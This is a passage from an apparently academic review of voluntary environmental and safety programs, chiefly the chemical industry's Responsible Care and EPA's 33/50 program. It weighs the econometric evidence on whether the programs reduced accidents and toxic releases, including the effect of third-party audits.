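### How far to trust the estimate

The estimated reduction is large almost entirely because members' predicted accident rate without the program is so high. That rate, 4.31 accidents per 100 plants, is nearly four times the rate among non-members. Members' plants had about 126 accidents over the period, and the estimate implies that the program prevented about 237 more. That could be true if unusually dangerous plants joined, but no comparable group of plants outside the program had nearly that many accidents.

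The table's second row also shows an impossible result. The 212 accidents most relevant to the program are a subset of the 304, so a plant cannot be more likely to have one of them than to have an accident of any sort. Yet the predicted rate without membership is 6.70 for the subset and 4.31 for all accidents, so at least one of the two predictions must be badly wrong. This can happen because Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated a separate model for each outcome, without requiring the predictions to be consistent.

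A likely reason is that accidents are rare. The model assumes that the unmeasured factors follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution, and an accident rate of about 1 percent lies far out in its tail. There, a small change in the estimated correlation or in the shape of the tail can greatly change the predicted rate. The model can also produce an estimate from the assumed distribution alone, without an instrument, so it is hard to tell how much of the result comes from the instrument.

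The estimate is also imprecise. In the two economists' slides, the effect on all accidents is significant only at the 10 percent level. The 95 percent interval for the average effect across all plants, not just members' plants, runs from about 4.0 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year to 0.4 more. The estimated effect on fatal accidents is not significant. A clear fall in these would have been the most convincing evidence, because an employer can hardly leave a death unreported, but 110 fatal accidents are too few to detect anything but a very large change.

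Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also tried matching, which needs neither the instrument nor the assumed correlation. The estimated reduction was 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year, less than a quarter of the main estimate. Members had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year, so the estimate implies they would have had 2.25 without the program, a reduction of about 29 percent. Matching doesn't adjust for unmeasured differences between members and non-members, so it would understate the benefit if the most dangerous plants joined and overstate it if the firms that joined had managers who already cared more about safety. Still, comparing members with similar non-members was enough to reverse the raw gap, and a 29 percent reduction is easier to believe than a reduction of two-thirds.

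The two economists report savings of $180 million to $800 million a year, a range that reflects the gap between the two methods. They multiplied each estimated reduction by the 1,037 member plants and by $26 million of property damage per accident. That damage figure comes from studies of accidents in the chemical and petrochemical industries, and it is surely too high for some of the accidents they counted, since a fall, for example, can kill a worker without damaging the plant.

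The instrument, a firm's pollutant share, also has problems. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that controlling hazardous air pollutants is separate from preventing accidents. Pollution equipment burns or absorbs the pollutants before they leave the plant, while safety work means fitting guards and preventing dangerous pressure. Different agencies regulate the two, and illnesses from long exposure appear too late to count as accidents. This argument is persuasive for equipment at the end of a pipe, but less so for a plant that replaces a toxic, flammable solvent or seals its leaks, since either change could prevent fires as well as pollution. The pollutant share also depends on what a firm makes and how, which may affect accident risk directly even after adjusting for industry.

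Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, later doubted the link between the instrument and joining. They expected firms with a high share of hazardous pollutants to be less willing to join, because these firms already spent so much on mandatory controls. In their data from 1995 to 2010, the relationship was negative but not statistically significant. Either sign therefore has a plausible explanation, and the sign changed between data sets. This weakens the explanation of why the instrument should predict membership, though it doesn't prove that the instrument affects accidents directly.

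The same team later fit a similar joint model to 20,281 plant-years and found no reduction in accidents among members. The estimate of c was +0.12, with a 95 percent interval of −0.34 to +0.58, which excludes the original estimate of −0.54. They suggested that the program had worked only in its early years, or that other firms had since caught up by copying members' methods.

Their later results make even that conclusion uncertain. In *The Effects of Third Party Certification on Voluntary Self-Regulation of Accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2017) used about half as many plant-years from the same period and estimated an effect of −0.63, a slightly larger reduction than the original but far from significant. When they split the period, the estimate was +0.49 for 1995 to 2004 and −0.88 for 2005 to 2010, with only the second significant at the 10 percent level. If the program had worked only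 at first, the reduction should have appeared in the earlier years instead. The fuller data set contained only 150 accidents in sixteen years, so modest changes in the sample can reverse the result.

### Why accidents might fall when pollution did not

If the accident result is right, it remains to be explained why firms in the same program reduced accidents but not pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran suggest that firms had more to gain from preventing accidents. Fewer accidents mean fewer liability claims and lower insurance costs, but several of the chemicals in the TRI were unregulated, so a firm might gain nothing by cutting them.

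The costs differ too. Cutting pollution often means redesigning a process or buying treatment equipment, while a plant can prevent some accidents through closer management. Workers also have their own reason to help prevent accidents, which can injure them.

But if safe practice is in every plant's interest, firms outside the program should pursue it too. Li and colleagues make this argument to try to explain why outside certification had no detectable effect on accidents. Private benefit can therefore explain why members would follow the safety codes, but not why they would do so more than non-members.

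Finger and Gamper-Rabindran fill this gap by arguing that managers overlook safety measures that would pay for themselves until something draws their attention to them. In Responsible Care, the yearly self-assessment that each chief executive signed could do so. Executives of leading firms also pressed laggards at quarterly regional meetings, and plants had to audit their own safety. Without such audits, senior managers may not hear about danger. In a survey of the drilling contractor Transocean's crew weeks before the 2010 blowout, 46 percent felt that some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

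The idea comes from research on government inspections, including *A Behavioral Approach to Compliance* (1989), which examined injuries and OSHA inspections at 6,842 manufacturing plants. As Mendeloff and Gray (2005) describe the theory, an inspection that finds serious problems surprises managers, and a fine alarms them further. They then pay more attention to safety, including hazards that no rule covers. Mendeloff and Gray test the theory by checking whether injuries fall after an inspection only where a safety standard applies or also where none does.

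Researchers could also test whether Responsible Care worked through its codes' specific practices or by raising managers' attention in general. Of the 304 accidents, 92 fell outside the group most relevant to the program. If membership raised attention in general, these should have become rarer too. If only the other 212 became rarer, the specific practices would be the better explanation. The raw rates for the 92 are almost equal, about 0.40 per 100 plant-years for members and 0.38 for non-members, but raw rates cannot show whether membership reduced either group of accidents.

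Differences in insurance offer a way to test whether members reduced accidents to save money. Large firms often pay for their own workers' injuries or pay premiums that rise with their own claims, while a small firm's premium depends mostly on the claims of similar businesses. A large firm therefore saves more by preventing an accident. If savings were the reason, membership should have reduced accidents more at firms whose injury costs depend more on their own accidents.

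A similar test for pollution is whether members cut releases of chemicals that are expensive to lose or likely to bring lawsuits more than they cut releases of cheap, unregulated ones. The TRI already holds much of the necessary data.

Workers' exposure to chemicals costs employers less than accidents do. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2012), in *Protecting Workers from Adverse Chemical Exposure*, studied this exposure at 1,103 chemical plants between 1984 and 2009, using air samplers that workers wore during OSHA inspections. A professional association of industrial hygienists publishes voluntary exposure limits, many of them stricter than the legal ones. On average, plants cut exposure by almost as much as the legal limits required, but by only a tenth of what the voluntary limits recommended.

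This fits the private-benefit explanation. Workers harmed by chemicals struggle to prove that their employer was grossly negligent, and in many states they cannot sue at all, so a plant that ignores the voluntary limits may face few consequences. The study does not measure the effect of a program, because firms do not join anything when the hygienists publish a limit. But it does suggest that voluntary standards accomplish little when employers gain little from following them, even when workers' health is at stake.

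### What members gained

Responsible Care may also have helped chemical companies by limiting the financial damage from accidents. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King (2008) measured how much one company's accident hurt the share prices of others. They used newspaper reports from 1980 to 2000 to identify 92 accidents that injured or killed someone and did not coincide with other major news about the company. Their sample contained 735 firms with chemical operations.

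For each accident, they predicted how the other firms' shares would move over five days, based on how those shares usually moved with the stock market. The difference between the actual and predicted movement is the "abnormal return". If a share normally moves by the same percentage as the market, but drops 0.1 percent while the market gains 1 percent, its abnormal return is −1.1 percent.

Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3 percent of their share price. Between Bhopal and the start of the program, the loss was about 1.1 percent. From 1990 on, it was negligible. The early figure rests on very few accidents, since only about 4 percent of the observations predate Bhopal. Barnett and King tested whether fading memories of the disaster could account for the later improvement and found that the time since Bhopal did not explain it.

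They also made a comparison that does not depend on investors' general mood. Before the program, an accident at a member of the trade association lowered other firms' stock returns by about 0.8 percentage points more than an accident elsewhere did. Once the program existed, an accident at a member lowered them by about 0.3 points less than one elsewhere. The difference-in-differences estimate is therefore roughly 1.1 points in the program's favor, but its precision is doubtful. The 30,751 observations come from just 92 accidents, and chemical shares tend to move together after each one, yet the reported standard errors are about as small as they would be if every observation were independent.

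Members' shares were no better protected than non-members' when another firm had an accident. The whole industry benefited, which gave firms a reason to stay outside and let members do the work. Barnett and King think this work was mainly communication. Members gave thousands of plant tours and met local officials, so an accident came as less of a shock, and they coordinated their response when one occurred. Barnett and King did not measure how much members communicated. Their results concern the loss per accident, so they fit either a program that made plants safer or one that only reassured people.

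Members may have received a more direct reward from the safety regulator. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, tested whether OSHA inspected members less often. They focused on planned inspections, the only type that a plant's current performance does not trigger. OSHA also inspects after events such as accidents and complaints, and a safer plant would have fewer of those inspections even if OSHA gave members no special treatment.

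Li and Khanna found that members had fewer planned inspections, and possibly more lenient ones, but were no less likely to be inspected overall. An earlier version, *Does Voluntary Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (2016), found the same on both counts. Because firms might join in response to inspections, Li and Khanna first modeled which firms would join, then corrected the estimate using the part of membership that the model didn't explain.

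If members' overall chance of an inspection really was unchanged, they must have had more inspections prompted by accidents, complaints and other problems. That would be surprising if their plants had become much safer, but it is weak evidence against the accident result. Plants in Li and colleagues' data averaged about nine inspections and only 0.7 serious accidents per 100 plant-years, so even a large fall in accidents would barely change the number of inspections.

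## The EPA's 33/50 program

Responsible Care never told its members how much pollution to cut. The US government's 33/50 program did set a figure, though only for the country as a whole, and it covered chemicals that plants already had to report to the TRI. EPA also recorded which companies it invited, when it wrote to them and which accepted. Even with these records, economists could not agree on whether the program worked. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, counted three earlier studies that credited it with a reduction and three that did not, and then sided with the doubters. (Two economists named Khanna take part in this dispute. Neha Khanna is Vidovic's co-author, and Madhu Khanna worked on most of the studies that found a reduction.)

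### What EPA asked of companies

The program covered 17 chemicals, including benzene, solvents such as toluene, and metals such as lead and mercury. EPA wanted national releases of these chemicals to fall 33 percent below their 1988 level by 1992 and 50 percent below it by 1995. "Releases" includes waste that a plant sends elsewhere for treatment or disposal. The program's main purpose, according to its final report (EPA 1999), was to see whether voluntary partnerships could bring cuts faster than regulation alone.

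Participating companies set their own goals. Most chose a figure, but some tied their goal to production or made a general promise without a number. A company could ignore the invitation, or join and later drop out, without penalty. EPA gave participants a certificate and mentioned them in its reports. It also offered technical advice to both participants and non-participants.

EPA was able to check the pledges of 779 companies, of which 593 kept them and 186 did not. The 186 had promised to cut their releases by about half from the 1988 level, but they released 1 percent more in 1995 than in 1990. Some may have been free riding, though a company could also have tried and missed its goal because its production grew.

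EPA sent the invitations in five waves. The first went to the "top 600" companies, those with the largest releases, though mergers and corrections to the mailing list reduced the number to 509.

| Invitation | Companies | Joined | Percent joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1991 ("top 600") | 509 | 328 | 64 |
| July 1991 | 4,534 | 819 | 18 |
| July 1992 | 940 | 60 | 6 |
| January 1993 | 818 | 40 | 5 |
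| January 1994 | 754 | 40 | 5 |
| Not contacted | 2,612 | 7 | 0.3 |

In all, 1,294 companies joined. They were only 13 percent of those eligible, but they accounted for 62 percent of the 1988 releases.

### A target met a year early

Releases of the 17 chemicals fell by half, from 1,496 million pounds in 1988 to 748 million in 1994, a year ahead of schedule. By 1995 they were 55 percent below their 1988 level. EPA attributes most of the reduction to participants.

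However, EPA counted reductions from 1988 and did not send its first invitations until March 1991. By 1990 releases had already fallen by 231 million pounds, almost a third of what the final goal required. In 1991 releases were 1,016 million pounds, only 14 million above the goal for 1992. The program may have caused some of the 1991 drop, but most invited companies did not hear from EPA until July. EPA knew about the earlier decline, since its press release announcing the first pledges reported that releases had fallen from 1.4 billion pounds in 1988 to 1.3 billion in 1989 (EPA 1991).

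The 1988 baseline let companies claim credit for cuts they had made before the program began. Suppose a company released 100 tons in 1988 and 70 in 1990, then joined and reached 65 in 1995. It could report a 35 percent reduction, though 30 of those points came before the program. The companies with measurable pledges promised to cut 370 million pounds from their 1988 total, and by 1990 they had already cut 164 million. There is still a fair argument for an early baseline. If EPA had counted from 1991, a company that cleaned up in 1989 would have had less left to cut and might have looked worse than one that had waited.

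*Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases* (Bi and Khanna, 2008) points out that companies faced other pressures to cut the same chemicals. Two of the 17 damage the ozone layer, and an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol, required countries to phase them out by 1996. One of these two, the solvent 1,1,1-trichloroethane, accounts for about a fifth of the total reduction. In 1990 Congress classified all 17 as hazardous air pollutants, so companies could expect strict technology standards later. The TRI had also begun to bring polluters bad publicity in 1989.

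The treaty cannot explain the whole decline, because releases of the other 15 chemicals also fell by half between 1988 and 1995. EPA also reports that releases of these 15 chemicals fell by 40 percent from 1990 to 1995, while releases of TRI chemicals outside the program fell by 25 percent. Before the program, releases of the two groups had fallen at similar rates, about 16 and 14 percent over two years. This comparison is better evidence for the program than the early success, but the expected air standards may have affected the targeted chemicals more than the others.

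The goal was also measured in pounds, regardless of toxicity. Toluene accounted for the largest cut, 199 million pounds, while releases of cadmium, a highly toxic metal, rose 30 percent between 1988 and 1995. The total excluded waste that plants sent away for recycling, so a plant that sent 100 pounds of used solvent to a recycler instead of a disposal site could report a 100-pound reduction while using as much solvent as before.

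### Participants were already cutting faster

Between 1988 and 1995, participants cut their releases by 64 percent and other companies cut theirs by 40 percent, a gap of 24 percentage points. Measured from 1990, the gap is 19 points. The gap measures the program's effect only if both groups would have cut their releases by the same percentage without the program.

Before the program, between 1988 and 1990, participants' releases fell by 20.5 percent, compared with 7.1 percent for other companies. The table shows average yearly percentage changes, calculated from EPA's totals.

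| | 1988–1990 | 1990–1995 | Speed-up, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | −10.8 | −14.6 | 3.8 |
| Non-participants | −3.6 | −8.5 | 4.9 |

Both groups began cutting releases faster, and non-participants sped up slightly more. If each group had continued at its earlier rate, participants' releases would have fallen by 44 percent from 1990 to 1995 and non-participants' by 17 percent. They actually fell by 55 and 36 percent. Participants' releases therefore ended up about 20 percent below their earlier trend, and non-participants' about 23 percent below theirs. The large apparent benefit of participating disappears once the comparison allows for these earlier trends.

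Two years is a short time from which to project a trend, though. Companies usually make the cheapest cuts first, so the program may have kept participants' cuts from slowing after 1990. It may also have helped companies that didn't join, since EPA wrote to thousands of them and offered them the same technical advice.

Vidovic and Khanna's data give little support to the idea that companies joined to claim credit for earlier cuts. Companies that had cut more pounds between 1988 and 1990 were more likely to join, but the association nearly disappears when Vidovic and Khanna control for which companies EPA invited first. The largest polluters had the most pounds to cut, and EPA pursued them hardest.

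### The first studies

Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, found that participation significantly reduced chemical companies' releases. They estimated each company's probability of joining from traits such as its potential legal liabilities and the cost of complying with regulation, then used that probability, instead of actual participation, to explain releases. This works only if some of the traits are valid instruments, and fear of liability probably isn't one, since it can also lead a company to cut its releases directly.

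In 2007 Vidovic and Neha Khanna studied companies in a wider range of industries from 1991 to 1995. When they adjusted for both the changes that affected all companies in a given year and each company's cuts before the program, the program's effect disappeared.

Adjusting for yearly changes common to all companies keeps the program from getting credit for a general decline in releases. But if EPA's letters and advice led all companies to cut their releases, including those that didn't join, the model counts those cuts as part of the general decline. Vidovic and Khanna attribute the decline to causes outside the program, but their method cannot rule out that the program caused some of it.

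Adjusting for common yearly changes does not always remove the effect. Innes and Sam (2008) made this adjustment in a broader sample of manufacturers and still found that participants reduced their releases. According to Bi and Khanna's review of this work, the reduction appeared during the program and in the three years after it. The studies therefore probably disagree partly because they covered different companies and treated those companies' earlier cuts differently.

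Gamper-Rabindran (2006), in *Did the EPA's voluntary industrial toxics program reduce emissions*, studied plants and left out the two ozone-depleting chemicals. She compared how much each plant's releases changed from before the program to after it, and analyzed releases to air, water and elsewhere separately. A plant can cut its air emissions by trapping a chemical in wastewater, so a fall in one type of release may only mean that the chemical left by another route. Gamper-Rabindran also warned that some companies may have met the goal by recycling more of a chemical rather than using less of it.

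The results differed by industry and by type of release, with significant reductions in some cases and none in others. Bi and Khanna take them as evidence that the program worked in some industries, while Vidovic and Khanna list the study among those that found the program ineffective. A program could work in one industry and fail in another, so the average result could depend on which industries a researcher included.

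### How the choice of sample reverses the answer

Even the raw figures can support opposite conclusions. The table shows Vidovic and Khanna's figures for the percentage fall in releases of the targeted chemicals between 1991 and 1995, before any statistical adjustment. The numbers of participants and non-participants are in parentheses.

| Comparison | Participants | Non-participants | Difference |
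|---|---|---|---|
| All companies that EPA contacted (1,287 and 6,143) | 41.8 | 30.4 | +11.4 |
| Publicly traded companies in the sample (197 and 171) | 42.4 | 43.6 | −1.2 |
| Plants of all participating companies (1,060 and 5,751) | 52.3 | 39.5 | +12.8 |
| Plants of publicly traded participating companies (126 and 1,908) | 46.3 | 42.8 | +3.5 |

Suppose participants and non-participants each released 1,000 tons in 1991. If their releases fell by the averages for all contacted companies, participants would release 582 tons in 1995 and non-participants 696, so the program would seem to have prevented 114 tons. If they fell by the averages for publicly traded companies, participants would release 576 tons and non-participants 564, so the program would seem to have added 12 tons.

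Participants' results are nearly the same in both samples. The reversal comes from the non-participants, whose reduction grows from 30.4 to 43.6 percent when the sample excludes thousands of private companies. Researchers often restrict a study to publicly traded companies because those companies publish the financial data used in the statistical models. Here that restriction removed 97 percent of the non-participants.

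The smaller sample is fairer in one respect, because it compares participants with companies that face similar pressure from investors and the press. But the two groups still differed greatly. Vidovic and Khanna's *Sensitivity Analysis* (2011), a supplement to their main paper, reports that in 1990 publicly traded participants released an average of 2.1 million pounds of the targeted chemicals each, compared with 0.3 million for non-participants. The EPA had invited 66 percent of the participants in its first wave, but only 13 percent of the non-participants.

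The result is also fragile because the sample is small. The 171 non-participants together released only about 50 million pounds in 1990, so the difference of 1.2 percentage points amounts to roughly 600,000 pounds, which one or two large plants could account for. It is reasonable to conclude from this sample that participants and non-participants made similar cuts, but not that joining did harm.

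Because their sample might not be representative, Vidovic and Khanna repeated their analysis with 8,583 plants, including those of private companies. In this sample, participating plants cut releases by 50.9 percent and others by 38.6 percent. They still found no significant effect in their statistical model.

### Companies and plants

A company counted as a participant even if only one of its plants took part. Company-level studies could therefore credit the program with changes at plants that had not joined. In Bi and Khanna's data, participating companies owned 5,852 plants, but only 1,033 of them had made their own commitment to EPA.

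Bi and Khanna compared participating plants with all other eligible plants, including those of companies outside the program. Their 2008 draft covers 12,463 plants. In simplified form, the model is

change in log releases this year = ρ × change in log releases last year + γ × participation

The estimate of γ was −0.35. At that estimate, a plant that would otherwise have stayed at 100 tons would drop to about 70 tons in its first year as a participant. When Bi and Khanna instead counted every plant of a participating company as a participant, the estimate shrank to −0.06.

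This is about what one would expect if only the plants that made a commitment responded, because they were 18 percent of the plants that participating companies owned, and 18 percent of −0.35 is −0.06. The published version, *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Bi and Khanna 2012), also reports that participating plants cut their releases significantly faster and that the effect looks weaker in company-level data.

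Vidovic and Khanna also used plant-level commitments, but they compared participating plants only with other plants whose parent companies had joined. The EPA recognized the company whichever plant did the work, so a single plant had little to gain from making its own commitment. This comparison therefore suits their question, which was whether voluntary promises work without such a reward.

Vidovic and Khanna's method is less suited to measuring the program's whole effect. A company that has made a pledge has to cut its releases somewhere, even if none of its plants has made a separate commitment. Suppose a company owns two plants that each release 100 tons, and only one of them commits. If the program leads the company to cut both plants to 80 tons, comparing them gives an effect of zero, although the program prevented 40 tons of releases. If the company instead cuts only the committed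 plant, to 60 tons, the comparison gives −40, the full effect. The method therefore measures what a plant's commitment adds to its parent company's pledge, and misses any reduction that the pledge produced at all the company's plants alike.

Bi and Khanna compared participating plants with plants of companies outside the program, which can capture more of the program's effect. But differences between companies that join and those that don't can also affect the result. Vidovic and Khanna reduced this problem by including only companies that joined.

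### Similar estimates, opposite conclusions

Vidovic and Khanna conclude that participation did not reduce plants' releases, but their estimates do not show that the effect was zero. Their model for publicly traded companies is roughly

log releases this year = ρ × log releases last year + γ × participation

In the model's first version, ρ is 0.77 and γ is −0.56. A plant that would otherwise have stayed at 100 tons would fall to 57 tons in its first year as a participant. The 95 percent interval runs from 25 to 129 tons, so the data are consistent with anything from a very large reduction to a substantial increase. A version that adjusts for government inspections gives a larger, statistically significant reduction.

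After five years, the first version and Bi and Khanna's estimate both imply releases of about 17 tons instead of 100, though Bi and Khanna's implies fewer if part of each year's change carries over into the next, as their model assumes. The main difference is that Bi and Khanna's estimate is precise enough to be statistically significant, partly because their sample contains 860 participating plants rather than 126.

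Both estimates are hard to believe. In Vidovic and Khanna's sample of 8,583 plants, participating plants cut their total releases by about half between 1991 and 1995. If the program had lowered their releases by 0.35 log points a year over those four years, then without it they would have released about four times as much in 1995, or about twice their 1991 level. Other plants' releases fell by 39 percent over the same period. The models count each plant equally, whereas large plants dominate the totals, so the estimates need not match the totals exactly. Even so, it is hard to see why releases would have risen so much at participating plants alone.

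The draft's results are more extreme when plants are split by when they joined. Bi and Khanna found that plants that joined in 1991 cut their releases by an extra 0.88 log points a year, while those that joined later showed no significant reduction. They suggest that early participants were large polluters under pressure to improve, and that later ones may have taken advantage of the program's good reputation. Over five years, the estimate for early participants implies releases about 99 percent lower than without the program. An effect that large can't be right, though early participants may still have done better than later ones.

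Bi and Khanna found almost the same effect for the two ozone-depleting chemicals (−0.29) as for the other 15 (−0.30). This supports their result, because if participants had only been preparing for the ban, the effect should have been limited to the two banned chemicals.

Vidovic and Khanna's model can understate the program's effect because it adjusts for plant size using total toxic releases, which include the 17 targeted chemicals. Suppose a plant releases 100 tons of targeted chemicals and 100 tons of others, and the program leads it to cut the targeted ones to 50. Its total falls from 200 tons to 150, so the model treats it as a smaller plant, which would be expected to release less anyway. The model then attributes part of the reduction to the plant's size instead of the program.

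In the supplement, Vidovic and Khanna allow for the possibility that total releases respond to the same causes as the targeted ones. The estimates then shrink toward zero, ranging from −0.10 to −0.38, and none is significant. If the size adjustment had been hiding a benefit, one would expect the estimates to move further from zero, but they are too imprecise to settle the question. Weighting the chemicals by toxicity does not produce a significant effect either.

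Vidovic and Khanna also applied Bi and Khanna's statistical method to their own data. Participation appeared to increase releases, though the estimate was significant only at the 10 percent level. So even with the same method, the direction of the estimated effect depended on the data set.

### Invitations as an instrument

EPA decided when to invite each company, and participation differed between the waves of invitations. Among the top 600 companies, 64 percent joined, compared with 18 percent of those invited in July 1991. Researchers could use the timing of invitations as an instrument to address self-selection, but only if timing was related to pollution solely through its effect on participation.

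But EPA chose the first group for its large releases. These companies had more to cut, attracted more publicity and expected more regulation, so they might have improved faster than other companies even without the program. EPA's staff also followed up more with them, which may have led some to cut releases without joining. This may also have happened with the Ohio invitations that Griffiths and colleagues studied. The same problem would arise with AI pledges if a government selected developers for their size.

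Comparing companies just above and just below the cutoff for the top 600 would be more convincing, since they should have had similar releases before the program. Researchers would still have to separate the effect of joining from the effect of EPA's extra attention. Differences in when companies received their letters do little to help isolate either effect, because the first two waves were only four months apart and TRI data are annual. The later waves mostly went to companies that had only recently begun reporting the chemicals, which makes them a poor comparison for long-established polluters.

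The invitations were also a weak instrument for plant-level participation. In Vidovic and Khanna's sample, 88 percent of non-participating plants belonged to companies invited in the first wave, compared with 52 percent of participating plants. After they adjusted for other traits, an early invitation did not significantly predict whether a plant joined. Bi and Khanna also found the first wave too weak to use alone, so they combined it with the second. Their instrument therefore separated companies invited in 1991 from those invited later or never.

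Vidovic and Khanna relied on two more factors that they assumed would affect releases only through participation. One was the plant's share of its parent company's releases of the targeted chemicals, which predicted joining only at the 10 percent significance level. The other was the change in the plant's releases between 1988 and 1990, which did not significantly predict joining. The assumption is also doubtful for this second factor, since a plant that was already reducing its releases might well have continued regardless. When Bi and Khanna tried the same factor in their model, statistical tests rejected it as invalid.

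### Inspections, management and the years after

Innes and Sam found signs that companies joined partly in the hope of gentler enforcement, although EPA had said that joining would not affect how it enforced the law. They also found evidence that companies wanted to head off consumer boycotts and new regulation, but none that they joined to attract environmentally minded customers. In an earlier version, *Voluntary Pollution Abatement*, Innes and Sam (2003) concluded that EPA did ease its oversight of participants.

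That finding complicates the description of 33/50 as a program with no rewards or penalties. If companies expected fewer inspections, they had a reason to join beyond a certificate. It also complicates comparisons between participants and other companies. Inspectors who spend less time on participants can spend more on non-participants, who may clean up in response. The program could then reduce participants' releases even if a comparison with non-participants showed no difference.

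Participation was also associated with changes in how companies managed pollution. *How do Voluntary Pollution Reduction Programs (VPRs) Work*, by Sam, Innes and Khanna, examines whether joining led companies to adopt new environmental management practices and whether those practices made joining more likely. One such practice is total quality environmental management, which applies quality control methods to waste and pollution. A company using it might trace each source of waste and correct the process that causes it, as it would with defective products.

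Bi and Khanna report that, in this research, program participants were more likely to adopt the management practice, which further reduced their releases. Participation was still associated with lower releases after the researchers adjusted for adoption. If the program caused companies to adopt the practice, this adjustment would understate the program's full benefit by leaving out the reductions from better management. But the adjustment would be necessary to avoid overstating that benefit if well-managed companies were just more willing to join.

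Bi and Khanna also looked at specific changes in production, such as replacing a chemical or modifying a process. For the 15 chemicals that the treaty did not ban, each additional change a plant made reduced releases by about 5 percent a year, apart from the effect of participation. This suggests that some of the reductions came from real changes at plants, not only from different reporting or more recycling.

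Such changes could outlast the program. In a sample of about 12,000 plants, participants adopted more measures to prevent waste at its source while the program was running, and also did more recycling and treatment, both for the 17 targeted chemicals and for others. After 1995 their higher rate of adoption continued for recycling and treatment, with a shift toward treatment, but not for the waste prevention that EPA had hoped to teach companies.

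National releases of the targeted chemicals kept falling after the program ended. EPA reports a drop of almost 11 percent between 1995 and 1996, while releases of other TRI chemicals barely changed. But participants' releases no longer fell faster than those of non-participants. They fell by 10.4 percent, compared with 11.0 percent for non-participants, so whatever caused the decline affected companies that had never joined at least as much as those that had. One year of data is too little to show that the program had no lasting effect, and participants could have kept their earlier gains even if they stopped improving faster.

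## Programs with and without outside auditors

Neither 33/50 nor the early Responsible Care program had outsiders check what companies had done, and many researchers blame this for the weak results. In the Tuck School of Business article, King says effective programs need, first, the ability to punish members and, second, clear, impartial evaluation. If no one checks, a firm can free ride without penalty, and firms that intend to do so have more reason to join.

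Self-assessment left room for members of Responsible Care to neglect the program's requirement that they make their environmental and safety policies public. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaigning organization, telephoned 192 plants owned by members and asked nine questions about these policies. Li and colleagues report that 58 percent of the plants responded and that 17 percent of those, or about 19 plants, answered every question. When the group repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the information.

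A plant that won't answer a campaigner's questions may still be clean, so testing the claim about auditors requires measuring what plants did. Comparing programs that use auditors with programs that don't is not enough, because the programs may differ in other ways. Some studies find that plants certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that uses auditors, improved more than others. But ISO 14001 is also open to every industry, started eight years after Responsible Care and has a different sponsor, and any of these differences could explain the greater improvement.

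### A new rule inside Responsible Care

A program that adds auditors partway through allows a cleaner test of auditing, because the industry, the association and most of the members stay the same. Self-selection is also less of a problem. A difference-in-differences comparison removes constant differences between members and other firms, and most members had joined years before anyone proposed audits, so few can have joined because of them.

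The American Chemistry Council approved such a rule for Responsible Care in June 2002. It required third-party certification, in which an outside auditor confirms that a member meets the program's requirements. From 2005 an accredited auditing firm had to visit each member's headquarters and a sample of its plants. Members had until the end of 2007 to pass, and had to renew the certificate every three years. They could choose an audit of Responsible Care's own management system or one that also covered ISO 14001. The council made other changes at about the same time, including changing the management system and adding a security code, so a before-and-after comparison measures the combined effect of all the changes.

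Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared members' plants with others in the chemical industry. They found no discernible average effect of certification on emissions. The result held in several models, including some with instrumental variables.

Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado's December 2013 draft, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, describes the data in more detail. It covers 935 plants, 409 of them owned by members. The table gives yearly air releases per plant, in pounds. The "typical plant" figures are geometric means, calculated from the draft's average logarithms, so that a few giant plants don't dominate.

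| | Before 2005 | From 2005 | Change in percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members, average | 190,000 | 120,000 | −37 |
| Non-members, average | 98,000 | 80,000 | −18 |
| Members, typical plant | 10,800 | 5,800 | −46 |
| Non-members, typical plant | 770 | 390 | −50 |

Average releases fell about twice as fast at members' plants as at non-members' plants, but the typical member plant cut its releases by a slightly smaller percentage than the typical non-member plant. Both can be true if members' largest plants made unusually big cuts.

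The draft's regressions, which adjust for lasting differences between plants and for changes common to all plants in a year, show the same split between pounds and percentages. In pounds, the estimated effect of certification is a reduction of about 27,600 per plant, or 15 percent of the average member plant's releases before 2005. The 95 percent interval runs from a reduction of 57,500 pounds to an increase of 2,300. In proportional terms, the estimate is a 5 percent increase, with an interval from a 12 percent reduction to a 26 percent increase.

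For the proportional measure, Vidovic and colleagues added one pound to every figure before taking logarithms so that they could include plants that reported zero. A drop from 10 pounds to none then counts as much as a drop from 100,000 pounds to about 9,000. Half of the yearly figures for non-members' plants were below 1,350 pounds, so trivial changes at tiny plants strongly affect the comparison.

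The draft's instruments were little help. In one version, the estimated effect in 2005 was a reduction of 7.1 million pounds per plant, more than forty times what an average member plant released. In 2014, Li and colleagues wrote that certification had reduced emissions, but they cited an even earlier draft, and the later versions did not support that claim.

Li and colleagues (2018) found no significant effect of certification on accidents either, with or without adjusting for self-selection. Their published study covers 1,136 plants owned by 566 firms, also from 1996 to 2010.

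Accidents are so rare, though, that such a study could miss a large improvement. In Li and colleagues' 2014 draft, which covered 1,460 plants, the estimate was 0.09 more accidents per 100 plants a year, with a 95 percent interval from 0.44 fewer to 0.62 more. Members' plants had 0.81 accidents per 100 a year over the whole period, so the audits could have halved that rate without the study detecting it. The pollution estimates are more precise. They make a very large proportional cut at the typical plant unlikely, but they don't rule out a cut of a tenth.

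### Why the audits may have changed so little

The auditors checked management systems. A member had to show that it set environmental goals, assigned people to them, measured progress and corrected failures, but the program set no limit on emissions. A plant that cut its releases from 100 tons to 60 could fail because it kept poor records, while a plant that released 100 tons could pass if it set a goal of 99 and documented its progress. The council also expected members to demonstrate progress, which auditors could also look for, but each company still chose its own goals.

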